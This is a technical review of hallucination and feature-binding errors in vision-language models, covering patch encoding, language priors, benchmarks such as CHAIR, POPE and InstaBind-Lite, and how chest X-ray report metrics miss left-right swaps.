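# Multimodal hallucination and feature binding errors in vision-language models and medical image reports

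## How these models describe images and what counts as an error

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text as output. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts, transcribe forms and draft reports on medical scans. The output is usually fluent but sometimes wrong about the image. Researchers call text that the image does not support a hallucination, a term taken from earlier work on text-only models.

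The word "hallucination" covers two kinds of mistake. Given a photograph of a red car and a blue van, a model may add a cyclist who is not there, which is a fabrication. It may also describe a blue car and a red van. Both vehicles and both colours are in the photograph, but the model has attached each colour to the wrong vehicle. This is a feature binding error, or misbinding. In a chest X-ray report, the same error can place a real disease on the wrong side of the body.

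### From patches to words

A model first cuts the image into square patches. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches, in the notation of *Beyond Token Stacking* (2026). LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that many studies still use, turns each 336 by 336 pixel image into 576 visual tokens, according to *Script* (2025). That works out to a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels on a side.

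A vision encoder then converts each patch into a vector, a list of about a thousand numbers. The encoder is usually a transformer, a network in which every position can use information from every other, so the vector for one patch also includes information about its surroundings. Most encoders have already been trained on a different task, often matching images to their captions. An encoder can do well at matching by detecting a car, a van, red and blue without recording which vehicle is which colour, because few competing captions differ only in that detail.

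Next a small network, the connector or projector, translates these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The results are the visual tokens. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole model as one chain of functions:

VLM(x, σ) = LM(FLAT(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ)))

Here x is the image, σ is the prompt, ψ is the vision encoder, CONN is the connector, and φ is the step that turns the prompt into vectors. FLAT joins the visual tokens and the prompt end to end into one sequence, which the language model LM processes. Connectors differ in how much they compress. From 576 patches, LLaVA's connector produces 576 tokens, Qwen2.5-VL's produces 144, and Idefics2's produces 64. The later Qwen3-VL also merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into one token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a second route added for detail, which sends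 features from three depths of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model.

The language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At step t it computes a probability for every possible next token,

p(yₜ | v, σ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where v stands for the visual tokens and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ for the words already written. It picks a token, appends it and repeats. Training rewards correct prediction of text. The visual tokens carry no loss of their own in the designs that Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, compared, so an accurate internal record of the image pays off only where it helps to predict the next word.

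Not every current model follows this plan. Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model, and some models have no encoder at all. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) describes one of these, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, in which a simple projection turns each 48-by-48-pixel patch directly into a visual token. Brown and colleagues trained the rival designs on the same data with the same total computation. They found that the models needed parameters reserved for vision but didn't need a separately pretrained encoder. Models without an encoder did worse on questions about images, especially charts and text within images, even after the researchers enlarged the language model to make up the difference in size.

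### Where detail goes missing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, gave models a picture of a coloured grid and a key that assigned a number to each colour, and asked for the numbers in order. With three colours, guessing gets a third of the cells right, and Qwen3-VL-8B got 35% right on 12-by-12 grids. The researchers then froze the model's vision encoder and trained a small network, called a probe, to recover the grid from the encoder's output. The probe was 100% correct on 32-by-32 grids, which showed that the encoder preserved the colour information but the model's answers did not reflect it. Commercial models varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash got 97% of nine-by-nine grids entirely right, while GPT-5-mini got none entirely right.

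On denser grids, the probe recovered a cell more reliably when the cell lay entirely within one patch than when a patch boundary crossed it. Whether the encoder preserves a small detail therefore depends partly on where that detail lies relative to the patch boundaries.

A probe is a lenient test because it is trained on labelled examples of the exact task. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites earlier research cautioning that probe accuracy needs to be compared with a control task, and that a drop in what probes can decode from one layer to the next does not measure how much information was lost. The grid experiment shows that the encoder's output contained the colours, but it doesn't show how much of the later failure came from the connector and how much from the language model.

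Li and colleagues examined the connector by comparing each image's nearest neighbours, meaning the images with the most similar vectors, before and after projection. LLaVA and Idefics2 kept roughly half of these neighbours and Qwen2.5-VL about a tenth. The researchers also trained networks to reconstruct the original patch vectors from the visual tokens. In LLaVA and Idefics2, wrong answers were associated with poor reconstruction of the patches that contained the answer. This association was absent in Qwen2.5-VL, whose visual tokens were better than its raw encoder output for finding similar photographs of birds. A connector can evidently rearrange information thoroughly without destroying it. Li and colleagues concede that a poor reconstruction may be the fault of the reconstruction network.

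### When text alone decides the word

Without the visual tokens, the formula above becomes p(yₜ | σ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), the probability of the next word given only the prompt and the words so far. This is the language prior. If the visual tokens barely shift the probabilities, the model writes what it would have written without the image. In *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, Long, Oh and colleagues (2025) give the standard example of a model that answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a green banana. They attribute this tendency to training in which text far outweighs images.

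Long and colleagues ran each question with and without its image and compared the model's internal states layer by layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the states diverged at around layers 18 to 20 for questions where the image mattered. Part of this pattern follows from the method, because the researchers sorted questions by whether removing the image changed the answer. A second result does not depend on that sorting. On a benchmark that requires vision, the size of the gap after those layers correlated with whether the answer was correct (a rank correlation of 0.72, against 0.15 for the earlier layers).

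The wording of a question can also help a model guess from its prior instead of relying on the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports a test of eleven models on 540 images, with four versions of the question for each image. Every model did worst on the version written to give the fewest hints.

The words a model has already written also affect what it writes next. Suppose a model drafting an X-ray report has written "left pleural effusion with adjacent". In radiologists' reports, the likely next words are "left basal atelectasis", a partial collapse of the lung beside the fluid. If the fluid is actually on the right, naming the wrong side has made the model more likely to invent a finding on the left.

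### What a chest X-ray report contains

On a chest X-ray, air-filled lung looks dark, while fluid and bone look pale. A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. An opacity is an area of lung that looks paler than it should, and pneumonia is one of many possible causes. The right lung has three lobes and the left has two, and radiologists use them to describe where a finding is.

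A typical radiology report has a Findings section, which describes the image, and an Impression section, which sums up what matters. It often gives the reason for the examination and compares the image with earlier ones. Much research relies on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-ray images from 227,835 examinations at a Boston hospital, with the radiologists' reports. According to *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the collection, the radiologist dictated each report while viewing the images and had the earlier scans, the reason for the examination and a short summary of the patient's condition. A sentence such as "unchanged since the previous study" therefore depends on information outside the image. A model trained on these reports learns to write such sentences whether or not it has a previous study to compare.

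Radiologists view a chest X-ray as if the patient stood facing them, so the patient's right side appears on the left of the image. Reports always use the patient's left and right, but captions of ordinary photographs often use the viewer's, so a model trained on many such captions has to apply the opposite rule to an X-ray. Letters on the image usually mark the side, and Johnson and colleagues kept these markings when they blacked out names and dates. They also show an example in which the orientation recorded in the image file was wrong.

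### One X-ray, three faulty reports

Suppose an X-ray shows a right pleural effusion and a left lower lobe opacity, and nothing else abnormal.

| Report | Text | Departure from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right pleural effusion. Left lower lobe opacity. | None |
| Fabrication | Right pleural effusion. Left lower lobe opacity. Right upper lobe nodule. | There is no nodule |
| Omission | Right pleural effusion. | The opacity is missing |
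| Misbinding | Left pleural effusion. Right lower lobe opacity. | Each finding is on the wrong side |

The last report lists the same findings as the correct one (pleural effusion and opacity) and the same locations (one left, one right, one lower lobe), but it swaps the sides. It puts the effusion on the left and the opacity on the right, when the effusion is on the right and the opacity is on the left. A reader who checks only the names of the findings would score the swapped report two out of two, while one who checks each finding together with its side would score it zero. Radiologists call this a laterality error, and a doctor who relied on the report could try to drain fluid from the wrong side of the chest.

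Omission differs from hallucination because it makes no claim about the image, and most studies count the two separately. But one added sentence can turn an omission into a hallucination. For example, a report that leaves out an abnormality in the left lung would contradict the image if it also stated that the lung is clear.

Published classifications divide these errors differently. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts hallucinations about photographs into wrong objects, wrong attributes and wrong relations. A wrong attribute may be a colour found nowhere in the picture or one that belongs to a neighbouring object, so the category includes both fabrication and misbinding. POPE and CHAIR, two widely used tests, focus on invented objects. In radiology, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) comes closer to the three errors in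 the table, with categories for under-detection, over-detection and mislocalisation. *ReXErr* (2024) lists six common categories of report error: false findings, omitted findings, wrong location, wrong severity, invented comparisons with earlier scans, and omitted comparisons. People also make binding errors. Psychologists call it an illusory conjunction when someone combines features of two real objects into one that does not exist.

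How much a swap counts depends on the scoring rule. The scoring method in *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) gives each finding a weight w based on its urgency, with 0.5 for findings that change treatment but are not emergencies. A correct finding scores w. A finding with errors of detail scores w · w/(w + E), where E is the penalty, and naming the wrong lung adds 0.5 to E. Each false finding subtracts its own weight, and the total is divided by the combined weight of all findings in the reference report, the radiologist's report used as the standard.

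If every finding in the example has a weight of 0.5, the report with the invented nodule earns 1.0, loses 0.5 and scores 0.5. The report with the missing opacity also scores 0.5, as does the swapped report, where each finding earns 0.25. The swapped report's score depends on the judge, a language model, treating "left effusion" and "right effusion" as the same finding with a wrong detail. If the judge treats them as different findings, the swapped report has two omissions and two fabrications, and the formula gives −0.5. The instructions for language-model judges in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) support both treatments. They require the side to agree before two findings match, but they also list a correct finding on the wrong side as a separate error category. Different studies may therefore count different numbers of swaps as fabrications.

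### Labels taken from reports

Reading thousands of reports by hand is slow, so researchers use programs to extract labels. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known one, built for a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford. It processes the Impression section of each report in three steps. First, it finds phrases that match any of 14 observations, such as pleural effusion or fracture. Second, it uses grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, so that "no pleural effusion" counts as negative. Third, it combines the mentions into one label per observation: 1 for present, 0 for absent, u for uncertain, or a blank if the report doesn't mention it. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) provides labels for the Boston images from the same program and from another called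 NegBio.

None of the 14 labels records which side of the body a finding is on. In Irvin and colleagues' example, "old right rib fractures" becomes Fracture = 1. The correct report and the swapped report in the table above both become Pleural Effusion = 1 and Lung Opacity = 1, with every other finding blank, so any score computed from those labels is the same for both. Baharoon and colleagues tested whether various metrics rank reports as radiologists do, and CheXbert, a score based on such labels, got none of their three cases about location right. Three cases is very few, but the result follows from the way the labels work.

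The labels can also be wrong. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists examined 120 MIMIC-CXR images and disagreed with the assigned label on 58 and 49 of them, respectively. In 61 cases the original report supported the radiologist against the label, which suggests that the extraction program made mistakes. The sample was small and deliberately balanced across findings, so these figures are not error rates for the whole collection.

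Even a perfect label would describe the report rather than the image. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had radiologists label 650 X-rays without seeing the reports, and the reports without seeing the X-rays. For some diseases, the model that ranked best against one set of labels failed against the other. This difference also affects what counts as a fabrication, because CRIMSON, like most report scores, treats a finding as false when it is missing from the reference report. If the radiologist left out something visible but trivial, a model that correctly mentions it is scored as hallucinating.

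### How hallucination in text differs

Bai and colleagues describe two kinds of hallucination in text-only models. A factuality error, such as a wrong date for a treaty, conflicts with known facts. A faithfulness error departs from the instructions or the supplied material, as when a summary includes a figure that the original document lacks. A checker can usually compare either kind of claim with another text.

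Checking a claim about an image resembles checking faithfulness to a source document, except that an image contains no sentences to compare. A person or another model has to look at the image again, and can make the same mistake. World knowledge is little help, because medical textbooks explain what a pleural effusion is but not which side this patient's effusion is on. Knowledge of what is typical can even cause errors, as the yellow banana shows. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) argues that the usual division in text research, between output that contradicts the source and output that adds to it, is too coarse for medical images because it ignores spatial relations and anatomy. The swapped report supports this criticism, since it both contradicts the image and adds a "left effusion".

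### Three assumptions behind the methods for text

Much of the work on making text models more factual assumes that the model already holds the right answer, that written evidence can settle a claim, and that the model's answers to a repeated question will differ when it is uncertain. There are reasons to doubt each assumption when the correct answer depends on an image.

A text model may have seen a fact thousands of times in training, so it may have stored knowledge that methods can draw out or reinforce. What a particular X-ray shows is not in any training set, so the model has to get it through the encoder and connector, once, when the question is asked. In simple cases, the information does get through. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. Simple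 classifiers could read the true colour from the early layers about equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". Right answers differed from wrong ones in how strongly the last layer favoured the true colour over the expected one. Adjusting the models' internal states to push them towards the image improved results by at most 3.8% and made some worse.

Unlike a banana, which is one large object with one striking colour, a faint opacity may be lost entirely in the encoder. With misbinding, a model may also encode "effusion", "opacity", "left" and "right" correctly but not reliably record which finding is on which side. Amplifying what the model has encoded would then strengthen all four concepts without making their pairing more reliable.

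Some methods check a model's claims against retrieved documents. This can catch some errors in X-ray reports. For example, an anatomy book is enough to rule out an opacity in the right lingula, because the lingula is part of the left lung. An opacity in the right lower lobe is a common finding, however, and no book can show whether a particular patient has one. The patient's earlier reports are better evidence, but they describe earlier images, and a new X-ray is often taken to find out what has changed. Retrieval should therefore help more with impossible or badly worded statements than with plausible findings that are absent from the image or reported on the wrong side.

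A popular test for errors is to ask a model the same question several times and distrust the answer if it varies. The test relies on the idea that unsure models contradict themselves, and it works when uncertainty spreads the probability over several answers. But every attempt at a question about an image starts from the same visual tokens. If those tokens have lost the relevant detail, the probabilities fall back towards the language prior, which may strongly favour one answer. Ten attempts at the blue banana may then all give "yellow". A model that consistently applies the viewer's left and right to X-rays would also name the wrong side every time. The test should therefore catch errors when the prior spreads probability over several answers and miss them when it strongly favours one.

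## Benchmarks of invented objects and misassigned attributes in photographs

Everyday photographs are convenient for counting hallucinations because large public collections already list the objects in each picture. Most early work used MSCOCO, in which people outlined and named objects from 80 categories, such as person, car and dining table. A program can compare a model's text with these lists without anyone looking at the image again. The lists don't record which colour or position belongs to which object, so the first benchmarks measured fabrication but not misbinding.

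### CHAIR and invented objects in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. A program turns the plurals in a caption into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to match words to MSCOCO categories, so "player" counts as a person. It treats compounds separately, so that "hot dog" doesn't add a dog. It then looks for each object among those that people outlined in the image or mentioned in their own captions of it. Using both sources matters, because people write "table" for coffee tables that nobody outlined, and they often leave out objects that somebody did. CHAIR consists of two scores:

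CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with an invented object / all captions

In one of Rohrbach and colleagues' examples, a model described a woman talking on a phone while sitting on a bench, but the photograph contained no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is invented, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 and CHAIRₛ for this caption is 1. This caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, while a caption that did not mention a bench scored 0.54.

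Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions from models of that time contained an invented object. Training a model to raise its CIDEr score could make this worse. In the TopDown model, it raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 but also raised the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Rohrbach and colleagues also trained a language model to predict the next word of a caption without the image. After "a plate of food with broccoli and a", its top prediction was "fork", the same object that a captioning model had invented. Models that hallucinated more tended to make errors that the language model would also predict, which was early evidence for the influence of the language prior.

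CHAIR scores depend heavily on caption length. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, for "a short caption" and found invented objects in 32.7% of its captions. When they asked for "a brief description", the share rose to 62.7% and the average length rose from 64 to 91. Length alone can have a large effect. If each mention has an independent 10% chance of being an invention, a caption with three mentions has a 27% chance of containing at least one invention (1 − 0.9³), and a caption with ten mentions has a 65% chance.

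A model can also improve its CHAIR score by writing less, because CHAIR does not penalize omissions. In a test of one remedy on LLaVA-1.5, *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026) reports that the share of captions with an invented object fell from 53.0% to 15.0%, while the share of object mentions that were invented fell only from 18.4% to 15.8%. Unless the remaining inventions were concentrated in a few captions, the model must have been mentioning far fewer objects.

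Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) reports a CHAIRₛ of 20.4% for LLaVA-1.5 before any remedy, less than half of the 53.0% above. Different prompts or caption lengths could explain the gap. *VIGOR* (2026) reports about 33% for two newer models, LLaDA-V and Lumina-DiMOO, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it from left to right. These scores are not enough to tell whether the two models hallucinate more or less than LLaVA-1.5.

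Matching words to categories causes further mistakes. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a caption calling an empty park a great place for people counts as inventing people. Some models appeared to hallucinate oranges frequently when they were only describing something as orange. CHAIR can also miss real errors. If a picture shows one person, on the left, a caption that adds a second person on the right still gets a perfect score because "person" is on the list.

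### POPE and yes/no questions

Li and colleagues wanted a test that didn't require parsing captions. In their benchmark, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a model answers questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They took 500 MSCOCO images and wrote six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. POPE has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen:

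- Random: any absent category.
- Popular: the absent categories that are most common in the whole collection.
- Adversarial: the absent categories that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

Each version has 3,000 questions, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". The popular and adversarial versions target the language prior. Li and colleagues had found that roughly half of the objects that models invented in captions came from the ten most common categories.

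Suppose a photograph shows a person, a dining table and a cup, and the three absent objects are a chair, a fork and a bottle. A model correctly answers "yes" for the three objects that are present but also answers "yes" for the chair. It has three true positives (TP), one false positive (FP) and no false negatives (FN), and its scores are

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 3/4

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 3/3

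F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.86

Accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. A model that answers "yes" to everything has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. In 2023, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial versions and had an F1 of 66.67%. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" at least 95% of the time.

That bias weakens one of the arguments for POPE. Li and colleagues reworded the question in four ways and found that LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, while its CHAIRᵢ ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four caption prompts. They took this as a sign that POPE is more stable. But a model that answers "yes" almost every time will have an F1 close to 66.7% however the question is worded. A comparison with captions is better evidence for POPE's validity. Of 1,445 objects that MiniGPT-4 marked as absent, only five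 appeared in its captions.

Models with similar scores on F1, the main metric in POPE, can also differ in how often they invent objects. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) tested 17 open models. InternVL2.5-26B ranked first, with an average F1 of 90.1%, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B ranked twelfth, with 88.7%. Yet the 26B model wrongly answered "yes" to 14% of the questions about absent objects, compared with 4% for the 78B model. The 78B model ranked lower because it missed more objects that MSCOCO lists as present.

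Neuhaus and Hein had two people check every image in POPE and agree on new labels. Of the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% should have been answered "no" and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The original annotators had labelled parsley as broccoli in one image and a scooter as a motorcycle in another. Only 1.7% of the labels for absent objects were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, mostly because the annotators had overlooked something small or partly hidden. After the corrections, InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth place to second and InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth.

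More recent scores are close to the maximum these faulty labels allow. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system in which a small model answers first and a larger one checks the doubtful cases. The table shows accuracy on each version of POPE.

| Model or system | Source | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Li and colleagues, 2023 | 88.7% | 81.4% | 74.4% |
| Ovis2-8B | Neuhaus and Hein, 2025 | 92.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
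| Qwen3-VL-2B | *SpecLook*, 2026 | 92.1% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| SpecLook | *SpecLook*, 2026 | 93.1% | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| SpecLook, corrected labels | *SpecLook*, 2026 | 96.8% | 94.7% | 93.7% |

Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous questions raised SpecLook's accuracy by about four points, which is more than the gap between the three newer entries. The paper also lists 234 answers that the small model gave confidently, without a closer look at any part of the image, and that are wrong according to the official labels. Under the new labels, 137 of these answers are correct and 41 are removed as ambiguous. Researchers often use POPE to measure remedies such as contrastive decoding, but a gain of one or two points means little when the label errors are this large. In the random version, a model could also beat chance without the image by answering "yes" for common objects.

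A model can score well on POPE and still invent objects. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests models on absent objects that look like something in the picture, such as a magazine where there is a newspaper. Ten models, five of them tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning, averaged 97% on questions about objects that were present and 78% on questions about the absent look-alikes. When the question assumed the look-alike was there, for example by asking where it was, accuracy fell to 44%. Among the five models tested both ways, reasoning lowered average accuracy on these misleading questions from 61% to 40%. A language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, chose the look-alikes, and some of the pairs may be debatable. However, accuracy was 73% when the same wording was used with an ordinary absent object, so visual similarity and misleading wording each contribute to the errors.

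### How current models stand

The strongest models of late 2026 have nearly solved simple questions about images when they get one try. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of which come with an image. Each question belongs to a family of four variants, and each model answered every variant six times. If a model gets c of the six right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

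pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model with five right answers out of six has an accuracy of 83%, but its pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the family score, the chance that 16 answers in a row are correct.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. Their family scores averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both measures, with 97.8% and 92.4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 had 93.4% and 73.7%. For comparison, one person working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right. (People didn't answer the variants.)

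Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, assigned these causes, and a second model attributed 72% to perception. More reasoning before the answer helped much less with images than with text. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for mathematics and symbol manipulation from 55% to 98%, but its vision score only from 67% to 70%.

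Asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question again would have exposed few of its errors. It was right 97.8% of the time on one try. The chance of at least one right answer in four tries was 97.9%, and the chance of four right answers was 97.5%. These figures are so close that nearly all of its errors must come from questions it got wrong every time. Other models varied more from one try to the next. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right.

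None of these figures measures how often models make mistakes in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several models had failed during development, and an image generator made most of the pictures. Their scoring also doesn't separate misbinding from other errors. For example, one question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, in order. The grader would mark a model wrong both for listing the right colours in the wrong order, which is a binding error, and for naming a colour that wasn't there.

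### Why tests for presence miss misbinding

If a caption for the photograph of a red car and a blue van describes a blue car and a red van, CHAIR counts no invented objects and gives the caption a score of zero, the best possible result. A model that made this error would still correctly answer "yes" to POPE's questions about whether the picture contains a car and whether it contains a van. Adding questions about whether it contains something red or something blue wouldn't reveal the error, however often the model made it, because both colours are present.

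Labels that programs extract from X-ray reports have the same weakness, since they record an effusion but not its side. To detect swapped features, a benchmark needs a record of which feature belongs to which object and questions that single out one object among several.

### InstaBind-Lite

*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 524 images containing 529 groups of objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars or a line of people. Each group has three to six members, and the benchmark records the colour, place in the row and neighbours of each of the 1,773 objects. For people, the colour is that of their upper-body clothing. The images come mostly from MSCOCO and the web, and Xu and colleagues rejected any with severe occlusion, strong reflections or uncertain colours.

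A program generated 9,580 questions from these records, at four levels:

| Level | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| L1, position to colour | What colour is the leftmost car? | 1,773 |
| L2, colour to position | Where is the red car? | 1,773 |
| L3, relation | What colour is the car to the right of the red car? | 2,488 |
| L4, verification | Is the middle car red? | 3,546 |

A wrong answer counts as a misbinding if it matches the colour or position of another object in the same group. For example, if four cars in a row are red, blue, white and black, the right answer to a question about the second car's colour is "blue". "Red" and "white" are misbindings from an adjacent car, and "black" is one from a car further away. Xu and colleagues count "green", which matches no car in the group, as an out-of-set hallucination.

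With Q for the number of questions, W for wrong answers, M for misbindings and A for misbindings from an adjacent object, the three main measures are

misbinding rate = M / Q

share of wrong answers = M / W

adjacency rate = A / M

Xu and colleagues tested five open models and two commercial ones. The table gives the results for the weakest open model and both commercial models.

| Model | Accuracy | Misbinding rate | Share of wrong answers | Adjacency rate |
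|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 50.4% | 84.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 29.2% | 78.4% |

LLaVA-1.5 answered a third of all questions with another object's colour or position. The other four open models had misbinding rates between 13.7% and 19.0%. The two commercial models had almost the same accuracy, but half of Qwen3-VL-Plus's errors were misbindings, compared with fewer than a third of Gemini-3.5-Flash's. Gemini gave an answer that matched nothing in the group on 9.7% of questions, compared with 7.5% for Qwen.

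Sampling error is small by comparison. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the images, keeping all questions about an image together, the 95% interval for Gemini's misbinding rate was 5.0% to 6.5%. They also checked by hand 200 of their program's classifications of the open models' answers and agreed with all of them.

### Do the wrong answers come from neighbours?

Across the seven models, 77% to 85% of misbindings came from an adjacent object. Xu and colleagues conclude that neighbouring objects of the same kind compete with one another, and that models aren't just picking colours at random from the row. These percentages are less striking than they look, because most objects in a short row are neighbours and random choice would often pick one too.

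In a row of n objects there are n(n − 1) ways to pick a target and a different object as the wrong source. In 2(n − 1) of them the two are adjacent. The chance that a randomly chosen source is adjacent is therefore

2(n − 1) / n(n − 1) = 2/n.

This is 67% for three objects, 50% for four, 40% for five and 33% for six. InstaBind-Lite has 391 groups of three, 98 of four, 32 of five and 8 of six. The average is 60% if each object is counted once as the target. It is about 66% for the relation questions, because more of them are about objects in the middle of a row than about those at the ends.

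The claim holds only in a weaker form, because random choice would account for most of the misbindings that came from adjacent objects. Adjacent objects supplied 77% to 85% of misbindings, compared with about 60% expected if models chose at random. Even the lower end of the 95% interval for Gemini's adjacency rate, 73.9%, is well above 60%.

The excess could arise in more than one way. Relation questions, which make up 26% of the total, name the colour of a neighbour, as in "the car to the right of the red car", so a model that merely repeats "red" from the question necessarily makes an adjacent misbinding. A model could also miscount. If it is asked about the third car from the left and looks at the second, it will report a neighbour's colour even if it has matched every colour to the correct car. Such slips are common elsewhere. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 173 of 303 counting errors were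 near misses, mostly off by one. Xu and colleagues add that they measured distance by order in the row, so their data can't separate the effect of being next to each other from the effect of being physically close.

### Cropping and prompting

To test whether nearby objects were causing the errors, Xu and colleagues cropped each image to the target with a 15% margin and asked for the colour of the object shown. They used the 4,261 questions in levels L1 and L3, which each ask for the colour of a single target.

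| Model | Accuracy, full image | Accuracy, cropped | Misbinding rate, full image | Misbinding rate, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.9% | 68.1% | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 62.2% | 71.4% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.0% | 69.6% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.6% | 69.4% | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.9% | 66.7% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 71.5% | 71.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
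| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 74.2% | 71.8% | 8.9% | 10.0% |

Cropping helped the three models with the most misbindings and did little or nothing for the others. Xu and colleagues interpreted the large improvements as evidence of competition between objects. But cropping also removes a step from the task, because the model no longer has to find the third car from the left before naming its colour. LLaVA-1.5 may have improved for this reason or because the neighbouring objects were gone.

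The results for cropped images also cast doubt on the measure of misbinding. All seven models still got 28% to 33% of the answers wrong when they were shown a close-up of one object and had to name a single colour. Between 9% and 16% of the answers counted as misbindings, although most or all of the other objects had been cropped out. Parts of an overlapping object can remain in a crop, but many of these misbindings are probably coincidences. In a row of white, grey and black cars, for example, a model that mistakes white for grey has named another car's colour.

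Gemini-3.5-Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus had misbinding rates that were no higher with the neighbours in view than without them, so much of what the benchmark records as misbinding in these two models could be ordinary confusion about colour. Their adjacency rates are evidence against that explanation because they exceed the roughly 60% expected from coincidental matches, though repeated colours and miscounting may have raised them. The evidence of misbinding is much clearer for LLaVA-1.5, where coincidence might account for about the 15% that remained after cropping, but not for the other 19 points.

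Prompting also had mixed results. Xu and colleagues asked the five open models to list the objects from left to right with their colours before answering, which only helps a model that can produce a correct list and then use it. InternVL3's misbinding rate fell from 14.0% to 9.7% and MiniCPM-V's from 19.0% to 15.5%, and both became slightly more accurate. Qwen2.5-VL made slightly fewer misbindings but more errors overall, and LLaVA-OneVision did slightly worse on both measures. LLaVA-1.5, which had gained the most from cropping, dropped from 54% accuracy to 32%.

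InstaBind-Lite shows that some models often give one object the colour of another, but a benchmark of photographs can't establish why. If a model writes "red" for a blue car beside a red one, it may have miscounted the cars, misread the colour, repeated a word from the question or attached the right colour to the wrong car. These causes are hard to separate in photographs because the number of objects, their spacing, their colours and the lighting all vary together. To separate them, researchers need scenes in which they can change one of these properties at a time.

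## Controlled scenes and internal measurements of feature binding

Psychologists use controlled scenes to study how people match features to objects. A typical scene contains a few dozen coloured letters or shapes on a plain background, and the researcher decides how many there are and which colours and shapes they share. Researchers have since shown the same kinds of image to vision-language models and examined the models' internal states to find where this matching fails.

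### The binding problem

Different groups of cells in the visual cortex respond to colour, orientation and motion. If the brain recorded only that red, blue, a square and a circle were present, it could not tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. The question of how it joins the features of each object without mixing them up with those of other objects is the binding problem. A neural network that gives each feature a vector and adds the vectors together faces the same ambiguity, because

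red + square + blue + circle = blue + square + red + circle.

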